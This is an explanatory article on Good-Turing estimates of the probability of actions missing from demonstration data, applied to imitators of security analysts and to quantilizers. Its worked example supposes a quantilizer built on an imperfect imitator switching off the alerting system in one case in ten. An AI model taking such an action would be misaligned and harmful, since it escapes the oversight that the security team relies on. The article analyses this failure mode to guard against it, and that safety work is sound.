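# Good-Turing and missing-mass estimates for human actions absent from demonstration data

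## The problem: a model of human behaviour gives weight to actions nobody recorded

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of how people acted, called demonstrations. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem, in which the program predicts what the person did in a given situation. Engineers use it in robotics and self-driving cars. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in the same terms, with the training text as a large set of demonstrations of human behaviour. Here, an imitator is any model trained to reproduce the probabilities with which people choose their actions.

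A finite record of human behaviour omits some actions that people occasionally take. A model that imitates people therefore has to give some probability to actions absent from its data, and part of that probability may go to actions no person would ever take. Statisticians can estimate how much total probability the unrecorded actions should get. The best-known method, Good-Turing estimation, uses the number of actions seen exactly once. Getting this total right matters most when another process searches the model's outputs for the ones that score best.

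### An alert log

Security analysts spend much of their day responding to automatic alerts. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on handling alerts with language-model agents, describes an existing system, AACT, that imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones.

Suppose a security team has a log of 10,000 human responses to one kind of alert, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. To tally them, someone must decide which responses count as the same. Two analysts who both lock the account but word their notes differently have presumably done the same thing. Each group of responses counted as the same is an action type, and this log contains 620 action types.

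| Times seen in the log | Action types | Responses they account for |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 300 | 300 |
| Twice | 110 | 220 |
| Three times | 60 | 180 |
| Four times | 40 | 160 |
| Five times or more | 110 | 9,140 |
| Total | 620 | 10,000 |

The log contains n = 10,000 responses and is lopsided, as records of human behaviour tend to be. Just 110 types make up 91% of the responses, while nearly half of all types occur only once. Types that occur once are called singletons, and their number, N1, is 300. Similarly, N2 = 110 types occur twice, N3 = 60 occur three times, and N4 = 40 occur four times.

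The log is a sample from the human distribution, p, which gives the true probability that these analysts choose each type of action when this alert comes up. The randomness can come from who is on shift, how the alerts differ in their details, and what an analyst happens to think of first that day. Nobody can observe p directly. The imitator has its own distribution, g, which anyone who can run the model can examine.

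The unseen set, U, contains every action type that is not in the log. The probability that the next human analyst's response will be of a type in U is p(U), which statisticians call the missing mass. The same probability for the model's response is g(U), the imitator's unseen mass.

U contains responses that analysts make only rarely, such as phoning the hotel where the employee claims to be staying, which might happen once in 50,000 alerts. It also contains the never-taken actions, H, for which the human distribution gives p(H) = 0 by definition. An action with probability zero cannot appear in a log of any length, so H always lies inside U. All of the missing mass therefore comes from the rare human responses, while the imitator's unseen mass can come from the rare responses, from H, or from both. Counts cannot separate the two kinds of action, because the hotel call and a never-taken action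 both have a count of zero.

### Why the imitator cannot put zero on everything unseen

The simplest imitator would copy the frequencies in the log. It would give each singleton a probability of 1 in 10,000 and everything in U a probability of zero. Such a model is almost certainly wrong. If the team had stopped recording a week earlier, some of the 300 singletons would be missing from the log, and nothing suggests that analysts would have stopped producing new responses after the final week.

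The usual training method also discourages models from giving any action zero probability. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the training objective as a sum over demonstrations, in which each term penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. With natural logarithms, which give the penalty in nats, the penalty is 4.6 for an action with a probability of 0.01 and 13.8 for one with a probability of one in a million. At a probability of zero the penalty is infinite, so a single demonstrated action that the model had ruled out would make the whole sum infinite.

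Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, work out what this does to language models. A model could achieve a low loss on fresh text by finding out exactly which words are impossible in each context, but language is too complex for that. The alternative is to hedge, with a little probability on every word. Developers often train on each text only once, so every training step deals with new data, about which the model must hedge again. Hewitt and colleagues propose to picture the result as a mixture:

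g = λ × (true distribution) + (1 − λ) × (a nearly uniform distribution)

with λ close to 1. They call this an idealized assumption. Real models also generalize, and may give an unseen word a high probability because similar words occurred in similar places. Still, the picture captures why some of the weight outside the data has little to do with what people do.

Forbidding every action below some probability threshold can rule out things people really do. Developers of language models routinely make such cuts when they generate text, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that true probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero, so only keeping everything guarantees that all the real possibilities are kept. Some popular rules cut far too much. One of them keeps the most likely words until they cover 95% of the probability. After "Donald", it deletes every continuation except "Trump", because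 GPT-2 large gives that word a probability of 0.96.

There is also an asymmetry in what training punishes. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) defines imitation risk as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's distribution to the model's, averaged over situations. In a single situation this is

D(p ‖ g) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / g(a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a. Every term carries the factor p(a), so a never-taken action contributes nothing of its own, whatever weight the imitator gives it. The only cost is the probability taken away from other actions. Suppose an imitator is perfect except that it moves 1% of its probability onto never-taken actions and scales everything else down to 99%. Its divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Now suppose that it makes the opposite mistake, and gives a probability of one in a million to something analysts do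 1% of the time. That costs about 0.08 nats, eight times as much. An imitator under this objective does better to include too much than too little.

The loss also doesn't measure how large the error is. The average loss equals the imitation risk (the model's divergence from the human distribution) plus the entropy of the human distribution, which measures how unpredictable people are. A loss of 2 nats could therefore come from a perfect model of erratic analysts or a poor model of predictable ones. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* notes that the loss can still be used to rank two models on the same task without knowing the entropy, but not to estimate the divergence itself.

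In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion for an idealized imitator that reasons by Bayes' rule and takes no training shortcuts. In a new situation, it must give meaningful credence to many actions that the demonstrator would never take, because its data are not enough to rule them out. On this view, the weight on H reflects justified uncertainty, and better engineering would reduce that weight but not remove it.

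### The imitator as a base distribution

If the imitator acts by drawing at random from g, a small error stays small. An imitator with a probability of one in a thousand on H produces a never-taken action about once in a thousand responses. But a faithful imitator is no better at the job than the people it copies, and designers usually want it to be better. A common remedy is to sample several candidate actions and execute the one with the highest score, as Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) do with robots in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*. The imitator then serves as a base distribution, a supply of reasonable actions from which something else selects.

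The quantilizer is the cleanest version of this idea. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. It responds to the worry that a score seldom covers everything its designers care about. MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a program told to win money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't include avoiding a market crash. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action will crash the market if that scores best.

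A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution. It ranks all the actions by score, then goes down the ranking from the top, adding up base probabilities until the sum reaches q. It discards everything below that point, so an action that straddles the cut keeps only the part of its probability above the cut. It then divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to one. At q = 1, the quantilizer is the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an agent that always takes the best-scoring action with nonzero base probability.

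Division by q is the only step that can raise an action's probability. Write b for the base distribution and Q for the quantilizer's, and it follows that for every action

Q(a) ≤ b(a) / q.

A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Let c(a) be the non-negative harm from action a that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base. The limit is therefore ten times the base's expected harm for a 0.1-quantilizer and a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The designers don't need to know what they forgot, because the bound holds for every such function c. Taylor also proved that no strategy within this limit achieves a higher expected score.

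The guarantee has limits even with an ideal base. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee fails if the part of an action's value that the score omits can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad.

A bound of "ten times the base" is useful only if the base distribution is fairly safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks, "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" Taylor suggested using human behaviour, giving each action the probability that a person would choose it. If analysts cause a disaster once in a million alerts, a 0.01-quantilizer over their actions causes one at most once in 10,000. But nobody can write such a distribution down. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay that builds on Taylor's paper, calls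 it natural to train a generative model on the actions humans take and use that instead.

Carey tested this on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, using networks trained by behavioural cloning on between 380 and 3,835 recorded runs of human play for each. The quantilizers beat agents that purely maximized the faulty score on all three, but clearly beat plain imitation on only one. Carey lists as one possible source of error that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution, not the distribution itself. The theorem is about b, but the builder has only a log and a model g fitted to it.

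### The guarantee holds for the base in use

A small example shows what that substitution can do. Suppose the analysts have only four options, and the score is the number of alerts still open an hour later, where fewer is better. Switching off the alerting system scores best. Locking the account comes next because it prevents repeat alerts, followed by closing the alert and then escalating it. No analyst ever switches the system off, but the imitator gives that action a probability of 1%, a large figure chosen to keep the arithmetic readable. The value of q is 0.1.

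| Action, best score first | Humans, p | Imitator, g | Quantilizer over p | Quantilizer over g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the alerting system | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Lock the account | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Close the alert | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Escalate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The quantilizer over g meets its guarantee, since it disables the alerts exactly ten times as often as the imitator does. That is one case out of ten. The humans' probability of disabling the alerts is zero, so a tenfold limit measured against them would rule the action out. Yet the imitator was close to the humans by the standard of its training, with a divergence of about 0.01 nats.

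Carey states that, in general, a strategy's performance has no lower limit once it gives any probability to an action that the demonstrators never take, because the unstated harm from that action could be any size. The error also doesn't have to involve H. If analysts do something once in 100,000 alerts and the imitator does it once in 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer may do it once in 100, a thousand times the human rate, because it can multiply the imitator's hundredfold error by ten.

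Summing the same inequality over the unseen set U shows that the quantilizer gives unprecedented actions a total probability of at most g(U)/q. If it used the analysts' own distribution instead of the imitator's, the bound would be p(U)/q. Anyone who wants to use the imitator in place of the analysts therefore has reason to ask first whether g(U) is about as large as p(U), given that the log contains no examples of actions in U.

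It also matters where inside U the weight falls. Suppose two imitators each put 2% of their probability on responses missing from the log. One spreads it over hotel calls and other unusual responses that some analyst will eventually try, and the other puts all of it on switching off the alerting system. The total alone doesn't show whether an imitator's weight is on unseen actions that people sometimes take or on ones they never would.

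## Estimating the unseen total from actions seen once

Good-Turing estimation, named after the British codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the actions that occur exactly once in a log to estimate the total probability of the actions missing from it. Nobody can add up the individual probabilities because there is no list of the missing actions.

*Concentration Bounds for Unigram Language Models* (Drukh and Mansour, 2005) gives an example in which the names in one graduate seminar are used to estimate how common each first name is at a university. The seminar has ten students: Alice, Bob, Charlie, Dan, Eve, Frank, two Georges and two Henrys. Six of them share their name with no one else in the seminar, so each of those six would have added a new name to the list if they had joined last. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next student has a name not on the list is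 therefore six out of ten.

The same procedure works on the alert log. Take out one of the 10,000 responses and look for its type among the remaining 9,999. The type will be missing only if the response was a singleton, which is true of 300 responses. The estimate of the missing mass is therefore

N1 / n = 300 / 10,000 = 3%.

This is a form of leave-one-out testing, which checks each observation against all the others. A team could instead count how many of the last 2,000 responses are absent from the first 8,000, but that would estimate the missing mass of a log of 8,000 and use only 2,000 test cases. Leave-one-out testing uses every response as a test case and compares it with the other 9,999.

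### Why the singleton share works

The derivation assumes that every response is an independent draw from the human distribution, which real logs satisfy only roughly. Give each action type a number i, and let p_i be its probability. A type fails to appear in n draws with probability (1 − p_i)^n, and when it fails to appear it adds p_i to the missing mass. Summing over all types gives the expected missing mass:

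E[p(U)] after n draws = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

Now take the singletons. A type occurs exactly once if one of the n draws produces it and the other n − 1 do not, which has probability n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of singletons. Dividing by n gives

E[N1 / n] = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1).

The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws instead of n. So the expected singleton share of a log of 10,000 actions exactly equals the expected missing mass of a log of 9,999.

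The phone call to the hotel, which analysts make once in 50,000 alerts, shows the match for a single type. The chance that it is absent from a log of 10,000 alerts is about 0.82, so its expected contribution to the missing mass is 0.82/50,000, or 0.0000164. The chance that it occurs exactly once is about 0.164, and dividing by 10,000 also gives 0.0000164. Common actions add almost nothing to either sum, because an action with a probability of 5% is practically certain to occur far more than once. Actions that are never taken have p_i = 0 and add nothing to either sum.

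The argument holds for any number of types and any distribution of probabilities among them, which helps to explain why the method is still used. Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, call it arguably the most popular estimator of the missing mass. The estimate doesn't give the number of unseen types, though. A missing mass of 3% could consist of 600 types with a probability of one in 20,000 each, or three million types with a probability of one in 100 million each.

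The difference of one draw introduces a slight bias. Subtracting the first sum from the second leaves Σ p_i² (1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is the expected total probability of the once-seen types, divided by n. That total can't exceed one, so the estimate is too high on average by at most 1/n. McAllester and Schapire prove this bound in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* as a corollary of a more general result. For the alert log, the bound is 0.01 percentage points. This average is over all the logs that the same analysts might have produced. Random variation makes the error in the estimate from any particular log much larger.

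Herbert Robbins, an American statistician, removed the bias in 1968 by taking one extra draw. By the identity above, the singleton share of n + 1 responses has the same expected value as the missing mass of the first n. If the team recorded one more response, Robbins's estimate for the original log would be 301/10,001 if the response were of a new type, 299/10,001 if it repeated a singleton, and 300/10,001 otherwise. Cohen and Sackrowitz (1990), in *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes*, describe the two estimators as essentially the same. With thousands of responses, there is no practical reason to prefer either. Robbins's version is useful in proofs that need exact unbiasedness, or for very small samples such as the seminar of ten people, where 1/n is a tenth.

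One can also leave the sample as it is and subtract an estimate of the bias. McAllester and Schapire conclude that this is hardly worthwhile, since the estimate seems to vary between samples by much more than 1/n.

### Once-seen actions are rarer than their counts suggest

If unseen types have 3% of the probability, the types in the log share the other 97%, but their recorded frequencies add up to 100%. The same leave-one-out argument shows where the excess is. Removing a response whose type occurs twice leaves one occurrence of that type. There are 2 × 110 = 220 such responses, so in 2.2% of removals, the removed response matches a type seen once in the remaining log. The estimated total probability of the 300 singletons is therefore 2.2%, compared with their recorded share of 3%.

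In general, the Good-Turing estimate of the total probability of all types that occur k times is

(k + 1) × N(k+1) / n,

where N(k+1) is the number of types that occur k + 1 times. At k = 0 this is N1/n again. McAllester and Schapire divide by n − k instead of n, which comes out of the algebra more directly. The two versions differ by a factor of 1 − k/n, as Drukh and Mansour note, or one part in 10,000 for the singletons in the alert log.

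| Times in the log | Action types | Recorded share | Good-Turing estimate | Adjusted count per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 0% | 3.0% | unknown |
| 1 | 300 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 110 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.64 |
| 3 | 60 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.67 |
| 4 or more | 150 | 93.0% | 91.4% | varies |

The adjusted count is the number of occurrences that would match the estimated probability. Each action seen once has a recorded frequency of 1 in 10,000, but an average estimated probability of only 0.73 in 10,000. An imitator that copied the recorded frequencies would therefore give these actions over a third too much weight.

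The reason is a selection effect. Suppose analysts give each of many responses once in 30,000 alerts on average. In a log of 10,000 alerts, about a quarter of these responses will occur exactly once and look three times as common as they are. Most of the others will be absent and look impossible. McAllester and Schapire give the extreme case of a large sample in which every item occurs only once. The singletons then make up 100% of the sample, but their true total probability is almost certainly near zero.

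The formula breaks down for high counts. If one action occurs 200 times and none occurs exactly 201 times, the estimate for the first is zero, which is clearly wrong. Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, fill such gaps by fitting a straight line to N1, N2, N3 and so on, plotted on logarithmic scales. They use the observed numbers for the lowest counts and switch to the line once the two no longer give significantly different results. Drukh and Mansour's error bounds support Good-Turing estimates for low counts and plain recorded frequencies for high counts. The missing-mass estimate is unaffected because it needs only N1.

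### From Enigma to word counts

Turing devised the method during the Second World War while working on Enigma, the German cipher machine. By Good's account, which McAllester and Schapire retell, part of the German navy's key was a three-letter sequence that someone chose from a book. The book listed all such sequences in random order, but people were likely to pick an entry that had been used before, such as one at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to use a sample of past entries to estimate the probability that the current, unknown entry was one of them. That probability is one minus the missing mass.

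*The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) is mostly about animals, but one worked example uses human choices, the openings of 385 chess games from the 1951 *British Chess Magazine*. Good counts two openings as the same if the first three moves by each side are identical and in the same order. There were 174 different openings, 126 of which occurred only once. The estimated missing mass is 126/385, or 33%, so a player who had learned all 174 could expect to recognize about 67% of future openings from the same population. For a player who had learned only the 48 that occurred at least twice, Good puts the figure at 55%. The openings seen once, which made up a third of the sample, would therefore account for only about 12% of future games.

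Good also fitted a curve to these data and got an estimate of 1,132 openings in total, but he warned that the sample was too small for that number to be reliable.

The method later became a standard tool in language modelling, where a program must assign probabilities to possible word sequences, most of which never occur in its training text. Speech recognition researchers at IBM used it in the 1980s. Researchers also had enough text to check the estimates directly.

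Church and Gale, in *Enhanced Good-Turing and Cat.Cal*, made such a check at AT&T Bell Laboratories with 44 million words of Associated Press news from 1988. The text contained about 400,000 different words, counting punctuation marks and treating "The" and "the" as different, so there were some 160 billion possible pairs of adjacent words. Church and Gale assigned the pairs in the text alternately to two halves, then used the counts in the first half to predict how often pairs would occur in the second.

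| Times a pair occurred in the first half | Predicted average in the second half | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000128 | 0.0000127 |
| 1 | 0.446 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 2.25 |

About 2.05 million word pairs occurred once in the first half, so Good-Turing predicts 2.05 million occurrences of previously unseen pairs in the second half, which is the same size. The actual number was about 0.3% lower. The two researchers used the same corpus again in a 1991 paper, and the textbook chapter *Statistical Inference* (2011) reproduces the results. In those results, the prediction was 2,018,046 and the outcome was 2,019,187, a difference of less than 0.1%. In both versions, roughly 9% of the word pairs in the second half were new.

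The design favoured the method because splitting alternate pairs from the same articles made the two halves almost as alike as two samples can be. Church and Gale chose this split because dividing the corpus into two half-years had produced "two quite different samples", which would have complicated a comparison of methods. The test is strong evidence for the arithmetic when the new data come from the same source as the old, but it doesn't show that counts from one half-year would predict the next equally well.

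Church and Gale also wanted to know which unseen pairs were more likely than others. The pair counts could not help, so they also used the frequency of each word on its own. This let them distinguish about 1,200 levels of probability among the unseen pairs, spanning five orders of magnitude.

### Add-one smoothing needs a known list

An older way to avoid zero probabilities, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to add one to every count. If there are s possible types, a type that occurs r times gets the probability

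(r + 1) / (n + s).

*Statistical Inference* notes that this is the correct Bayesian estimate under a uniform prior on the possible events. Its drawback is that it depends on s. For the alert log, add-one smoothing gives the unseen set a total of (s − 620)/(10,000 + s), which is 3.5% if 1,000 types are possible, 47% if 10,000 are, and 90% if 100,000 are. It would agree with Good-Turing if about 950 types were possible, but analysts can respond to an alert in any number of ways, and the log contains no value for s.

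In the news corpus, add-one smoothing would have given unseen word pairs 46.5% of the probability, five times the share they turned out to have. Adding a number smaller than one reduces the probability given to unseen pairs, but someone has to choose the number. *Statistical Inference* also objects that such formulas fit poorly at low counts, whatever number is added. Good objected in 1953 that methods of this family ignore the information in the full set of frequencies, such as how many types occur once and how many twice.

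Add-one smoothing makes more sense when the list of options is short and fixed. Suppose analysts respond to each alert by pressing one of eight buttons, and over 10,000 alerts they press seven of them many times each and the eighth never. No button was pressed exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the eighth button's probability is zero. Add-one smoothing gives 1/10,008, or about 0.01%, which is more sensible because someone may still press that button.

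### What more data would reveal

If the missing mass is 3%, the next 5,000 responses should contain fewer than 150 new types. Some of the new responses will repeat one another, and the missing mass falls as new types enter the log.

Good and George Toulmin worked out the correction in 1956. Suppose that the team collects t times as many responses again, so that t = 0.5 stands for 5,000 more. For a rare type with probability p, the chance of being absent from the old data is close to e^(−np), and the chance of then appearing in the new data is close to 1 − e^(−tnp). The expected number of new types is the sum, over all types, of

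e^(−np) × (1 − e^(−tnp)).

Expanding the bracket as a power series gives tnp − (tnp)²/2 + (tnp)³/6 and so on. Multiplied by e^(−np), the first term becomes t times the chance that the type occurs exactly once in the old log. The second becomes t² times the chance that it occurs exactly twice, and the pattern continues. Summing over types turns these chances into the expected values of N1, N2 and the rest, for which the log supplies observed numbers:

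new types ≈ t N1 − t² N2 + t³ N3 − t⁴ N4 + …

With t = 0.5, the first four terms for the alert log sum to 150 − 27.5 + 7.5 − 2.5, or about 127 new types.

The missing mass at any moment is the rate at which new types appear per response, so differentiating the series gives its expected value after the extra data:

missing mass ≈ (N1 − 2t N2 + 3t² N3 − 4t³ N4 + …) / n.

This comes to (300 − 110 + 45 − 20)/10,000, or about 2.15%, so 50% more data would remove a little over a quarter of the missing mass. This estimate is less stable than the estimated number of new types because its terms shrink more slowly. If 30 action types occurred five times, the next term would add about 0.09 percentage points to the missing mass, but only one type to the estimated 127 new types.

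The series is most useful for deciding whether to extend a log by a modest amount. Once the new data exceed the old, t is greater than one and its powers grow without limit, while the numbers N1, N2, N3 and so on fall only slowly. For 20,000 further responses, t is 2 and the first four terms are 600, −440, 480 and −640, so the running total goes from 600 to 160, then 640, then zero. If 30 types occurred five times, the fifth term would raise it to 960. Chance errors grow too, and one type more or less in N5 would change the total by 32. The missing-mass estimate becomes unstable at a smaller t. At t = 1, it is 2.6% after three terms and 1% after four.

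The log also limits what any formula can estimate. A type with a probability of one in a million is very unlikely to appear in 10,000 responses, but a log of several million would contain many such types. Statisticians have since found ways to damp the later terms, which extend the usable range to a larger multiple of the original sample size. That multiple grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

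Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, extrapolated much further when they asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. Efron and Thisted supplemented Good and Toulmin's theory with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value that a set of constraints allows, and settled for a lower bound of 35,000 further words.

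## Choosing what counts as one action and one independent draw

Human actions have no clear boundaries like the spaces between words that make Shakespeare's vocabulary fairly easy to count. An analyst has to decide which responses are the same action and which are independent draws before counting singletons. For a single log, these decisions can move the estimated missing mass from 0% to almost 100%.

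### Merging types never raises the missing mass

The 620 action types in the alert log group together responses that do the same thing. The team could instead treat two responses as the same only if the analysts pressed exactly the same keys, so a differently worded note would create a new type. Or it could sort all responses into three categories: closing the alert, escalating it and intervening directly.

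| What counts as the same action | Singletons | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| Identical keystrokes | 9,700 | 97% |
| Same action type | 300 | 3% |
| Same broad category | 0 | 0% |

Each figure is right for its own definition of an action. Almost every future response will involve a keystroke sequence that nobody has recorded, about 3% will be of a new action type, and practically none will fall outside the three categories.

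The figures fall as the types get coarser, and this is true of any log. Suppose that every fine type belongs to exactly one coarse type. If the coarse type of the next response is absent from the log, its fine type must be absent too, because any occurrence of the fine type would also have been an occurrence of the coarse one. Every response that is new under the coarse grouping is therefore new under the fine grouping, which gives

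p(U) under the coarse grouping ≤ p(U) under the fine grouping.

The same inequality holds for g(U), since the argument doesn't depend on who produces the next response. It also holds for the Good-Turing estimate, because merging types cannot add singletons. If a coarse type contains only one recorded response, that response's fine type also occurs only once.

A team can therefore make the missing mass as small as it likes, but a coarse type can hide a dangerous act inside a familiar category. For example, the category "direct intervention" includes both locking an account and switching off the alerting system. If the log contains thousands of locked accounts, an imitator that switches off the alerting system in 1% of cases still has an unseen mass of zero, as the analysts do. No action counts as never taken at this level, because analysts sometimes take actions in every category. A useful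 grouping separates two responses whenever one could do serious harm and the other could not.

The team should also set the grouping rule before the tally and apply it to new responses in the same way. Someone who looks through the 300 singletons for ones to merge into larger types will probably find some, and each merger lowers the estimate by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody has made the same effort for responses that have yet to occur.

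A similar problem arises when a team wants the missing mass of only one part of the action space, such as responses that change the firewall. The natural estimate is the number of singletons in that part, divided by n. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate's mean squared error (the average squared difference from the truth) shrinks at least as fast as 1/n if the team picks the part in advance. If the team picks it after looking at the log, the estimate can be badly wrong, but it remains accurate if the part comes from a sufficiently simple family or if the choice reveals little about the log.

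### Actions that never repeat exactly

Suppose the log consists of 10,000 incident reports, each a page long. No two are identical, so the Good-Turing estimate is 100%. This is correct, because the next report will also be new, but it is useless for checking an imitator. A model that writes nonsense also puts about 100% of its probability on unseen reports, so it matches the human figure.

Plans have the same problem even when their steps are familiar. If each step has an independent 3% chance of being a new action type, a 20-step plan has a 46% chance of containing at least one. Most of the other plans will still be new, because they combine known steps in an order nobody has recorded.

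One remedy is to group texts by meaning. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) estimate the missing mass of a language model's answers to a question. They count groups of equivalent answers instead of exact strings, using Llama 3 8B to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The same model also wrote the answers in two of their three tests. Errors in these judgments can change the estimate, because separating equivalent answers can create singletons and merging different answers can remove them.

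Another remedy is to replace "never seen" with "farther than a set distance r from anything seen". Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, introduces the idea by asking how likely lightning is to strike more than a kilometre from every previously observed strike. The missing mass becomes the probability that a new observation is more than r away from everything in the log. The estimate is the share of logged observations more than r away from all the others.

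This is leave-one-out testing again, but with near matches instead of exact ones. It requires about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 responses. On average the estimate is too high by at most 1/n, as in the ordinary case. A larger r can only lower the missing mass.

Maurer also found that the distance-based missing mass can be very unstable and hard to estimate in spaces with many dimensions. In one example, a huge number of equally likely responses are all more than r apart, but one additional, central response is within r of them all. The missing mass is zero if the central response is in the log, because every response is then within r of a logged one, and close to 100% if it is absent. When the central response has an even chance of appearing in the log, these two outcomes are equally likely. No formula can reliably estimate the average missing mass, because a log without the central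 response looks the same whether or not such a response exists.

To rule this out, Maurer uses h, the largest number of logged observations that fit inside one ball of radius r while being more than r apart from one another. The smaller h is, the less the estimate and the missing mass vary between logs. On a line, h is at most 2, and in a plane it is at most 5. The general limit in D dimensions is 3^D, but h can still be small in a space with many dimensions if the data vary in only a few ways. Maurer knows of no efficient method for computing h.

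Feldman and colleagues have since shown that a team with one log doesn't need this condition. For any fixed rule about which observations count as near, the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, provided the target is the missing mass of the log at hand. This is consistent with Maurer's example, where the estimate is zero if the log contains the central response and close to 100% if it doesn't. Each estimate is correct for its own log, though the team can't estimate the average over other possible logs from one log.

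Yi (2026), in *Good—Turing for neighborhoods*, proves a related result for new observations that fall near something seen exactly k times. The worst-case error is of the same order as for exact matches. For observations near something seen only once in a log of 10,000, Yi's bound on the mean squared error is 0.00237, or a typical error of at most about 5 percentage points. The team must again choose the rule for nearness in advance.

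None of these results determines which distance to use. "Lock the account" and "unlock the account" differ by two letters, so a distance based on spelling would count these opposite actions as near matches.

### Unseen situations and unseen actions

The alert log covers only one kind of alert. When an imitator handles many kinds, the situation may be new, the action may be new, or both may be familiar but never recorded together. For instance, operators may routinely shut down test servers but never have shut down the payroll server.

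The merging result helps to separate these cases. If each combination of situation and action counts as one type, ignoring the action merges these pairs into situations, and ignoring the situation merges them into actions. The missing mass of pairs is therefore at least as large as that of situations or of actions. If the missing mass is 2% for situations, 3% for actions and 12% for pairs, at least 7% of future cases will be new pairings of a familiar situation with a familiar action.

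*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) connects the missing mass of situations to an imitator's performance. A task lasts H steps, and the situation at each step is one of |S| states. The expert is deterministic, meaning that at a given step it always takes the same action in the same state. The data consist of N complete runs by the expert.

An imitator that copies the expert wherever it can makes mistakes only in states missing from the data. At each step, the probability that the expert's own path leads to such a state is the missing mass of states. A state with probability s contributes s(1 − s)^N to its expected value, which is never more than 4/(9N). Summing over all the states gives

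expected error rate per step ≤ (4/9) |S| / N.

One mistake can take the imitator into states that the expert never visits, where it may perform badly for the rest of the run. An error rate of ε can therefore reduce the total reward by as much as H²ε, if the reward for each step is between 0 and 1. With 50 states, 10 steps and 10,000 runs, the error rate is at most 0.22% on average, and the expected loss is at most 0.22 out of a possible 10. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid a worst-case loss proportional to |S|H²/N, even if it can ask the expert questions as it goes. A team that doesn't know the number of states could estimate the missing mass of states at each step directly from their singleton share.

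Analysts don't always act the same way in the same situation, so seeing it once doesn't reveal everything they might do. Rajaraman and colleagues also consider experts who choose at random, and an imitator that copies the recorded frequencies of their actions. The bound on the imitator's expected loss is larger than for deterministic experts only by a factor proportional to log N, and doesn't depend on the number of possible actions. Yet in each state it has seen, the imitator assigns zero probability to any action not recorded there. It does well because overestimates and underestimates of each action's frequency cancel out on average. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that an imitator gives unseen actions the right total probability.

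If a situation occurs only once, its log contains one response, which is a singleton. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is then 1/1, or 100%, whatever the analysts would do if they saw the same alert again. Noorani and colleagues avoid this problem by asking a language model the same question repeatedly, with average budgets of 7 to 30 answers per question. A security team could show the same alert to 30 analysts, but this costs more than querying a model.

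Otherwise, the team has to pool similar situations. In *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022) do something similar for robots and other systems whose exact states rarely repeat. They give each state a score between 0 and 1 for how well the imitator is likely to know the expert's action there, for example because the data contain many similar states. Pooling has the same drawback as merging types. If test servers and payroll servers share one log, shutting down either looks familiar.

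### A hundred people are not ten thousand draws

Good-Turing estimation also relies on independent draws. Suppose another security team has a log with 100 responses from each of 100 analysts. Each analyst uses a common repertoire for 95 responses and repeats a private habit, such as emailing a particular colleague, in the other five.

Every private habit occurs five times in the log, and every common response occurs many times. There are no singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate is 0%. According to a guide to estimating species numbers on R-universe, a site that hosts R packages, zero singletons mean that the unseen pool is roughly empty. That is reasonable for independent draws, but a new analyst with their own private habit will use it in 5% of responses, and the habit will be absent from the log.

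The solution is to leave out one person at a time instead of one response. Remove all 100 responses from one analyst and look for their types among the other 9,900. Five responses have no match, and this is true for every analyst. An equivalent method is to add up all the responses whose type only one person uses, which gives

(100 × 5) / 10,000 = 5%.

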